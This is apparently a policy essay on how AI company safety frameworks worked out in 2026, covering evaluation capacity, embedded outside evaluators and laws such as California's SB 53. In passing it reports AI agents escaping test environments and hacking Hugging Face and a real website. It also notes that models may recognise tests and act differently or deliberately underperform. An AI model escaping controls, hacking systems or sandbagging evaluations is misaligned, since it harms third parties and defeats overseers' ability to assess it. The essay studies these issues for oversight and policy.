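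Anthropic was under strong pressure that month. *Anthropic hits pause on release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a protest by more than 100 people outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a public statement that it was not a safe AI company. The timing makes pressure a plausible cause of the decision, but Anthropic has not published a dated record that would show which came first.

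Outsiders also have trouble telling how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have used its computers for later stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Anthropic's staffing decisions are better evidence that it gave up something real. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, many from the teams that build its models.

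### Evidence against lasting habits

Defenders hope that frameworks will make caution a habit, so that companies take care even where no rule requires it. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 counts against this, because it happened more than two and a half years after OpenAI adopted its framework.

OpenAI later concluded from tests that the safeguards it used for customers would have prevented the break-in, but it had not been using them in its own test environment. Its framework required safeguards before release for models rated High, but required them during development only for models rated Critical, and OpenAI had never given a model that rating. This suggests that the framework led the company to use safeguards where they were required, but not much beyond that.

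Anthropic had a similar gap. It monitored many of its internal agents, but wrote that its security work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It usually reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests had finished.

Anthropic also made repeated mistakes in training. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before answering. Developers try not to reward or punish this reasoning, because that might teach the model to hide what it is thinking. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally rewarded or punished the chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and had made the same kind of error at least once before.

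Anthropic responded better, freezing changes to its training environments for about a month, rebuilding the system and flagging more than 10% of the environments for repair. Even then, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. The company was learning from its own failures, but it did not present the repair as something its framework required.

It is harder to judge whether OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done so at the end of July. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, but added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said the team still existed. The spokesperson said it had separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement,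 all reporting to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

Both sides agree that senior people in different teams now handle different risks. Constantin worried that no single team could see the whole picture. That could matter because the Anthropic case suggests that a forcing function needs someone who can coordinate across departments. Jain may well fill that role. OpenAI also made the Astra finding about a week after the reported breakup, so it could still test a model and act on the result. It would take a longer record to tell whether the new arrangement works as well as the old one.

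### How to tell whether a framework made the difference

Most of these cases have several possible causes, and nobody can observe what the same company would have done without its framework. Comparing companies with and without frameworks would help only a little, because a company that already cares about safety is more likely to adopt a framework.

A better test would compare how one company handles different dangers. Anthropic's first ASL-3 classifiers covered only biological weapons, but the company now also uses classifiers to block prohibited cyber activity. If it began each project soon after its policy called for the protection, the timing would support Karnofsky's view. The policy would look less important if Anthropic had built equally strong safeguards against dangers the policy left out.

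Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework offers another test, because it removed the threat of a pause but kept the public goals. If staff work on safeguards mainly to avoid public embarrassment, they should make about as much progress as before on equally difficult ones. Counting completed goals won't show whether they have, since the company now picks goals it expects to achieve.

The most convincing evidence would be a company holding back a profitable model for months because of a test result, with no recent accident and little public pressure. The Astra delay comes closest, but it was short and began less than three weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Much of the other evidence is in company records of when managers assigned staff, which launches they postponed and what reasons they wrote down at the time. METR and other outside evaluators now have employee-like access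 at Anthropic, so they may be able to examine these records there.

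## Whether the frameworks built a lasting ability to test for dangerous capabilities

A threshold is only useful if somebody can find out whether a model has reached it. Defenders of the frameworks hoped that applying thresholds would build this ability, or evaluation capacity, and that it would outlast any one version of a policy. Evaluation capacity has five parts:

- valid tests, whose results track the real danger
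- staff who can design the tests and run them safely
- access to models, including unreleased ones, and to the company's records and controls
- independence from the company that made the model
- authority to make the company act on a bad result

Strength in one part of a testing program doesn't make up for weakness in another. A skilled tester who sees only the public version of a model will miss what the company does with it in-house, and a company can ignore a tester who has full access but no authority. Since 2023, access has improved a great deal, and staffing has improved too. But testers have had trouble keeping their tests up to date with the models, and outside testers have gained almost no authority.

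### How biology tests ended up in the grey zone

As long as models failed quick biology tests, a company could argue fairly convincingly that the risk was low. By February 2026, Anthropic had reported that its models passed most of these tests, so it could no longer make that argument. But passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity", and Karnofsky calls it the grey zone.

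A company that can't confirm or rule out a dangerous capability can still protect its own models, as Anthropic did with ASL-3. But Anthropic had also hoped to use a crossed threshold as evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Being unable to rule out a danger is a weak argument to bring to a government worried about falling behind. Karnofsky has since written that the 2023 plan probably overestimated how well capability tests would inform the world about risk.

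### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

One way out of the grey zone is to test whether a model helps beginners in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week test of this kind, run in the summer of 2025.

The trial randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Both groups worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants used a harmless stand-in virus, and the staff who scored the results did not know who had used AI.

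The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 AI users did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 people in the internet group (6.6%), not a meaningful difference.

The AI users did better on several smaller measures. In the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% of them succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis designed after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are also compatible with AI making success somewhat less likely.

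The trial was too small because the work was much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

Even a precise estimate would not have settled whether the risk was high. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 beginners who set out to make a pathogen would succeed without AI. A 1.4-fold improvement would raise that to 1.4 in 1,000, and a 2.6-fold improvement to 2.6 in 1,000. Whether either figure is alarming depends on how many people try, how many more would try if they expected AI to help, and how much harm one success would do. A trial like this can't measure any of those. This one also left out obtaining materials and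 setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

The models kept improving. The participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 came out before they finished. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate.

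This may well be the inconclusive trial that Anthropic mentioned the same month, when it noted that more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading AI companies set up, helped fund Hong and colleagues' work. But Anthropic did not name the trial, and six days after the paper's date, Karnofsky still described the results as forthcoming.

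### Whether the tests measure the danger

Hong and colleagues suspect that written tests overstate how much models can help beginners. Experts write the questions in technical language, and beginners often lack an expert's ability to recognize a bad answer and ask a better question. In the trial, the models frequently gave participants incorrect DNA sequences, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

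But the trial may understate what a more practiced user could achieve with AI. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI users never uploaded an image for a model to examine. The written tests probably overstate what people can do with AI and the trial probably understates it, but nobody knows by how much.

Researchers can also test novices at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without a science background did written and multiple-choice tasks over two months, and 47 people with technical backgrounds typically did one longer coding task each. Such studies avoid the expense of a laboratory, but given Hong and colleagues' result, help with computer tasks may not carry over to laboratory work.

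Cybersecurity is easier to test because a tester can set up a computer and let the model attack it. This test closely resembles the real danger, which helps explain how OpenAI reached a firm finding about Astra within a month.

Automated AI research is much harder to test for. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, the model had already reached the top of the scale on most of the company's autonomy tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company's judgment therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. People who use a model every day know something about its abilities, but their opinions are a poor substitute for a test. In its original May 2026 review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

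The problem remained even with better access. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw a good deal of confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure what to make of it.

Models can also sometimes recognize that they are being tested and behave differently. This is most damaging for tests of how a model tends to behave, since good behavior in a test may not continue outside it. A capability test could also give too low a result if the model deliberately underperformed.

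Tests also become outdated, because models reach the top score or the answers leak into their training data, as OpenAI feared had happened with one of the tests it gave Astra. A set of tests from 2023 is therefore of little use by 2026, but a group of people who know how to build the next set can remain useful.

### The people who run the tests

Funding for such people has grown quickly. In November 2025, METR (2025) told donors that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. By June 2026, METR (2026) had also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and published its software for running tests on a large scale, which at least one government unit uses.

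Governments have their own testers. The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models, and its counterparts include the European AI Office and a center at NIST, the US standards agency. METR is a partner of the UK institute, belongs to a NIST consortium and gives the European office technical help. A METR researcher was also a senior author of the biology trial. Sharing expertise makes sense while it is scarce, but doing so leaves several supposedly separate checks dependent on one nonprofit. If METR made a serious mistake or lost its access, all of them would be weaker.

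Testers also make mistakes that can hurt people outside the test. Irregular, a company that tests models for cyber abilities, ran an exercise in which OpenAI's models had to break into a fictional target. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them. The target's name matched a real web address, and a model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. OpenAI reports that the model relied on a basic security flaw and did not need a sophisticated escape.

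METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either. But as outside testers gain more access to unreleased models, the testers may become easier targets for thieves than the companies are.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Testing a finished model also reveals little about the company, such as whether it monitors every use of the model. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, wants companies to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside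 the company with access to its internal systems. Apollo has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its point about the break-in is hard to dispute.

Outside reviewers had already begun to get more access. METR saw internal documents and interviewed key employees for a 2025 review of Anthropic's risk assessment. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot that produced METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents working inside the companies.

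In September, Amodei went further and pledged to give evaluators access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk staff. Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's team had started work. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four partners: Apollo; METR; Transluce, which studies how AI models behave; and Goodfire, which analyzes what happens inside them.

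| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk across the company | Six staff with employee-like access; Anthropic can require redactions in preset categories |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert safeguards | Six staff for four months; limits on publishing what employees say |
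| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publishing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the pledge. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he thought OpenAI had picked credible partners and was glad it had acted voluntarily.

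Most of the work at OpenAI is about whether models act against their developers and whether anyone would notice. That matters, especially after the break-in, but outsiders can't use it to determine whether a model has crossed a biological or cyber threshold. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic comes closer to testing a threshold, since automated research is one of the abilities Anthropic's policy covers.

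### Who pays and who decides what to publish

OpenAI says outside testers protect a company against confirming its own beliefs, which is a good reason to use them. That protection is weaker if the testers depend on the company. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one contract, but a paid evaluator still has a reason to please its customer. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends.

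Karnofsky warned in February 2026 that many Anthropic employees share social circles with people at AI safety nonprofits and could become major donors to the organizations that might review the company. Anthropic's stock market listing in November has probably made this problem more pressing.

Publication has been harder to agree on than access. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI then sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. The fear is reasonable, but it creates a conflict, because some information that rivals would value is also central to judging the danger, such as how much AI speeds up a company's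 research.

When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in March, it found five redactions and thought the missing passages would have added little to the public's understanding. The redactions mattered more in METR's November study of research speed. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

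EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but decides whether material falls into a category it may redact. METR can tell readers when a redaction matters. Apollo Research has a similar right at OpenAI, and in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) it calls the right to explain the limits of its work essential. The public can now rely on METR's judgment as well as Anthropic's, which is a real improvement, but still can't check the reasoning.

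### Authority to act on the results

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Julie Andersen Hill, dean of the University of Wyoming's law school and an expert on bank regulation, told CNBC that the comparison leaves out the examiners' power. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026) relays the CNBC story in Chinese. The evaluators in Amodei's proposal can only investigate and report, whereas bank supervisors can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth, replace its managers or, in extreme cases, close it.

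Hill thought that if a company picks its evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions, the arrangement looks much like an internal compliance department. She acknowledged that bank supervision has failed to prevent major collapses, and that critics often accuse supervisors of getting too close to the banks, so giving evaluators more power would not guarantee that they used it well.

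An evaluator without a veto can still make a company's release decision harder to defend. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, told CNBC that evaluators can document risks that developers missed and so force an informed decision before release. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. But OpenAI still makes the decision, and it will face less public pressure from a warning it has partly redacted.

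### Pressure not to find anything

Strict consequences can distort tests, as Karnofsky warned about the pause in Anthropic's old policy. Someone has to decide how long to spend trying to get a model's best performance, what score counts as dangerous, and whether to run another experiment before reporting. In borderline cases, honest people can answer each of these questions either way. If every decision leans slightly toward avoiding the consequences, the final result can be badly wrong even if nobody lied.

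Anthropic's adoption of the ASL-3 safeguards fits Karnofsky's account, because they were practical for the company and it did not wait for proof that it needed them. A company facing a long pause would have wanted much stronger evidence.

The opposing view is that a company can easily ignore test results that have no consequences for it. If no finding can hold up a release, testers might be more candid, but they might also have less influence, because senior managers would have less reason to read their report before the release and their team would have more trouble getting staff and computing power.

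METR's May 2026 review of an Anthropic report gives some early evidence. Anthropic published the report under its new policy, which no longer included an automatic pause, and METR still found the reassuring conclusion poorly supported. Lowering the stakes was evidently not enough to produce a rigorous report, but the weakness may have come from immature science rather than from the stakes. The review did work as a check, because Anthropic let METR see confidential material and publish an unflattering verdict.

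Leaving the finding to outside evaluators would solve only part of the problem, because they face pressures too. Transluce hopes to follow its six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, on terms that OpenAI has not yet finalized. An evaluator in that position has a reason to avoid upsetting the company it evaluates, even if nobody mentions it.

### How much of this the frameworks caused

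Some of the capacity to test is older than the frameworks, and to a large extent testing produced them. METR, under its earlier name, tested GPT-4 before the model's release in March 2023, and its experience as a tester led it to the idea of a responsible scaling policy. By that summer, before Anthropic's policy took effect, the British government was assembling the team that became the AI Security Institute.

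The frameworks made the tests more specific. A general worry about AI and biology became the question of how much a model helps a novice, which Hong and colleagues tried to answer. METR has also found weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning by reviewing the Risk Reports that the company's policy requires. Karnofsky believes frameworks also helped because companies have responded to higher test scores by models by admitting greater risk and investing more in safeguards. He is probably right about Anthropic, where test results contributed directly to ASL-3.

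Other causes contributed more to the growth in 2026. METR had commitments from its funders, and governments paid for their own institutes. When Anthropic announced METR's access, it cited Amodei's September promise and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's own policy had required outside review only in narrow circumstances. Companies also have commercial reasons to understand their models. Mowshowitz cites a report from The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

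The new access may not last, because much of it depends on voluntary agreements, some of which run for only weeks or months. By December 15, 2026, Anthropic aims to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

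## Whether company frameworks became models for law

A bill that requires every company to do what the leading ones already do should be easier to pass than one that requires something nobody has tried. Its sponsors can point to a working example, and companies that already comply may welcome rules that bind their rivals too. Defenders of the frameworks therefore expect them to become the legal minimum, which legislators can raise as the practices mature.

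Critics expect company frameworks to limit what the law demands. They think legislators will treat current practice as the most they can reasonably require, write it into law and turn to other issues, and that companies will support the weak law because it keeps out a stronger one. Even Christiano, who defended the policies in 2023, took this possibility seriously.

If company frameworks set a minimum for legislation, one would expect laws to include at least some duties that companies had not already accepted, and governments to keep the power to tighten them. Those provisions would probably be dropped before a bill became law if the frameworks set a maximum instead.

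### From Seoul to New York

Four texts since 2024 have drawn heavily on company frameworks.

| Text | What it takes from frameworks | What it adds | Who enforces it | Required safeguard or halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Thresholds, safeguards, a published policy | A common deadline for publishing | Nobody | Promise to halt if risk stays above the company's own threshold |
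| EU code of practice, 2025 | Capability tiers, evaluations, safeguards | Four risks that every signatory must cover, outside evaluation, reports to the regulator | European Commission, through the AI Act | Proceed only if the company judges the risk acceptable |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Thresholds, safeguards, governance | A duty to follow the framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | State attorney general | None |
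| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as SB 53 | Incident reports within 72 hours, a state oversight office | State attorney general | None |

The Seoul commitments contain the clearest promise to stop. Sixteen companies agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody could penalize a company that broke its promise. The commitments probably did more to spread frameworks than to strengthen them. Three leading developers already had frameworks when the companies met in Seoul, and many others adopted them afterward.

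The EU went furthest beyond company practice. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the models. The code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these requirements. Companies may refuse to sign, as Meta did, but they must then show by other means that they comply.

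Much of the code's safety chapter resembles the company frameworks. A signatory defines tiers of dangerous capability, tests for them and plans safeguards for each. But it must consider weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, even if its own framework had left some of them out. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework three months before the code came out, and Google DeepMind added a manipulation threshold two months after. A signatory's security goals must also cover threats from insiders, some of whom Anthropic had excluded from its own standard that May.

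The code also comes closest to requiring a halt, since signatories may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. But they write their own criteria for "acceptable", so the rule's strength depends on whether the Commission is willing to challenge those criteria.

### What California copied and what it dropped

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) is the clearest case of a legislature borrowing from company frameworks. The legislature found that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. The law therefore requires large developers to publish a framework covering ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased model weights.

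The bill's history shows lawmakers borrowing from company frameworks. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), quoted Google on a model that had crossed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks and OpenAI on models close to helping novices make biological threats. The committee observed that both companies were reporting against thresholds, which it called "ubiquitous" in the industry, while the bill asked only about testing and safeguards. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, agreed to add thresholds. Without the frameworks, he might not have had such a convenient example to copy.

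SB 53 also made a voluntary policy enforceable. A large developer must comply with its own framework, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. It must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

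SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a framework. A company must describe how it "approaches" each subject, but the law doesn't require any safeguards. A company can comply easily by promising very little, and it risks a penalty if it makes a strict promise and breaks it, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to recommend weaker promises. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause about eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. It gave other reasons, but the law had made that commitment riskier to leave in place.

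The penalty is small, at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a developer "large". Only the attorney general can sue.

An earlier version of the bill would have been tougher. In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes Wiener had made to meet opponents' concerns. He had removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer. He had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and made the assessments of internal use confidential. Most of these changes limited outsiders' ability to check or tighten what companies were doing, so the companies' own frameworks look much like a ceiling on what the law would require.

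But frameworks may not be the cause, since industry groups would have fought audits anyway. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed even the narrowed bill, which Anthropic supported.

New York's RAISE Act was cut back even more before it became law. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required independent audits and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. They kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an oversight office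 in the state's Department of Financial Services.

### Models that fall below the computing-power trigger

SB 53 classifies models by the amount of computation used to train them, whereas company frameworks start from what a model can do. The law defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

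On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used less compute than the threshold in California's SB 53. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Anthropic therefore seems to have counted compute much as California does, and most of its 2026 models are not frontier models under SB 53.

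Anthropic itself is probably still covered, because training a single model above the line makes a company a frontier developer. One participant in the backslashN discussion pointed out that the disclosure doesn't rule out Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above it. But most of a covered company's duties apply only to its frontier models. For a Claude model below the line, SB 53 requires no framework, no published risk assessment at release and no summary of the risks from internal use. It encourages incident reports but doesn't require them. The whistleblower rules are broader and protect safety staff who report catastrophic dangers from any of the company's general-purpose models, so an employee could be free to report a danger that the company had no duty to disclose.

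New York's amended act uses the same 10^26 figure and largely follows California's definitions, so it has the same gap. The version that passed in 2025 would also have covered some smaller models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a larger one's outputs.

McCandlish argued that relying on a threshold of 10^26 training FLOPs alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. He may be right, but a lower threshold might not have been enough to cover it. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July 2025 version of the bill would also have counted damage to property or money. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can qualify without injuring anyone, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk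 and wasn't in a test designed to elicit that behavior. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, so lawyers could have disputed whether the break-in qualified.

Legislators had anticipated the problem with the trigger. The July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that more efficient training could reduce the computation needed to build a dangerous model. Because of that risk, the bill let the attorney general update the definition until Wiener removed that power. The Department of Technology must now recommend changes by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

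Anthropic has recommended lowering the trigger to 10^25 since June 2026. IT之家 reports that the company expects the change to affect it more than most developers because it believes its training is more efficient. The EU already uses 10^25 as its default, and the Commission can designate models below it based on other criteria, such as test performance or number of users. Lowering the number alone would only delay the problem. If the computation needed to reach the same capability falls by two-thirds each year, a tenfold cut would delay it by about two years.

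A trigger based on capability would match the danger better, but a company can't be sure what a model can do until after training it. Computation is easier to estimate in advance, and SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to favor definitions that let developers know early whether the law covers them. The governor's expert working group had recommended using computation only as a simple first filter. A law could use that filter and still require tests of any model close to the leading ones in ability. For now, the companies' voluntary frameworks cover models that California's law does not.

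### A federal ceiling

The floor-or-ceiling question became more concrete in October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would have preempted state laws on frontier AI, replacing them with federal law.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the draft bill's terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds came from the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53, a modest California disclosure rule, where they determine which risks a company has to describe and manage. Anthropic's draft added "imminent" and would have used them to limit when the government could step in.

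Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's would let evaluators certify themselves, without standards or licenses. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. The court would give no deference to the department or the evaluators and would have to consider the harm to the developer. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

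The draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research, as Hashim acknowledged. But it would never have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe. If Congress enacted rules based on the practices of 2026 and barred the states from going further, only Congress could strengthen them. That would defeat the incrementalist argument for starting with weak rules, which depends on somebody being able to revise them.

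Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which he explained that congressional offices had asked what the company's policy proposals would look like as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. His explanation is believable, but the first text a company gives legislators tends to become the starting point for bargaining.

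Anthropic's public position has changed since then, or at least become clearer. Sunil (2026), in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*, reported that in June the company asked Congress not to block state rules without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that any federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He added that companies that obeyed the law should still be liable for harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed on both points. Anthropic has not yet published a bill based on this position.

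### Proposals that go beyond current frameworks

The same essay by Amodei proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself without people in control), and measures to pace the frontier of AI. The first three would require by law what Anthropic already does to some extent. The last two would limit how fast companies build AI, which no American law does. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

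OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed shared thresholds that companies would adopt themselves. As Kaplan describes the plan, companies would agree on "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. No company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached an agreed milestone. This is an if-then commitment with one important improvement, because sharing thresholds would prevent any company from setting itself an easy one.

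Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss figures in reply, but he saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning, so a company could make its models much more capable without getting closer to the limit. Pachocki's plan would need other measurements too, and it allows for them. The plan is also voluntary, so a company under pressure could leave.

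The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, is also voluntary. Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would be an agreement between governments. The Prime Minister's Office announced on November 30 that Andy Burnham would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek common rules on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. More than two years after the Seoul commitments, Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee asked for such a law in September.

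### The first real test of enforcement in Europe

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

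Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as this month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

The companies may have a defense. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers the tests in which the agents escaped. But the code of practice expects signatories to manage serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development. If the lawyers are right, the most serious publicly known AI incidents of 2026 could fall outside European law because they happened during testing, and outside California's because of its definitions. A win for the Commission would show that a regulator can hold a company to standards that began as voluntary policy.

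### Whether frameworks, accidents or elections moved lawmakers

According to California's legislative record, company frameworks had a clear but limited role in shaping SB 53. The bill's findings mention them, and the committee used them to improve the bill. But the findings also credit testimony at hearings and the governor's working group, which existed because of an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required safeguards before training, the ability to shut a model down, and outside audits, and it would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

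SB 1047 counts against the simplest form of both theories. Legislators wrote and passed demanding rules when few companies had a framework, so they didn't need a settled industry practice to copy. The frameworks that did exist didn't keep them from asking for more. In the parts of the veto message that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, Newsom objected that the bill focused on the largest models and lacked an empirical basis, but he didn't argue that the companies' own policies were enough. In September 2025, he signed the narrower bill, which was built on those policies. After the strong bill failed, frameworks may have made it easier to enact a weak law.

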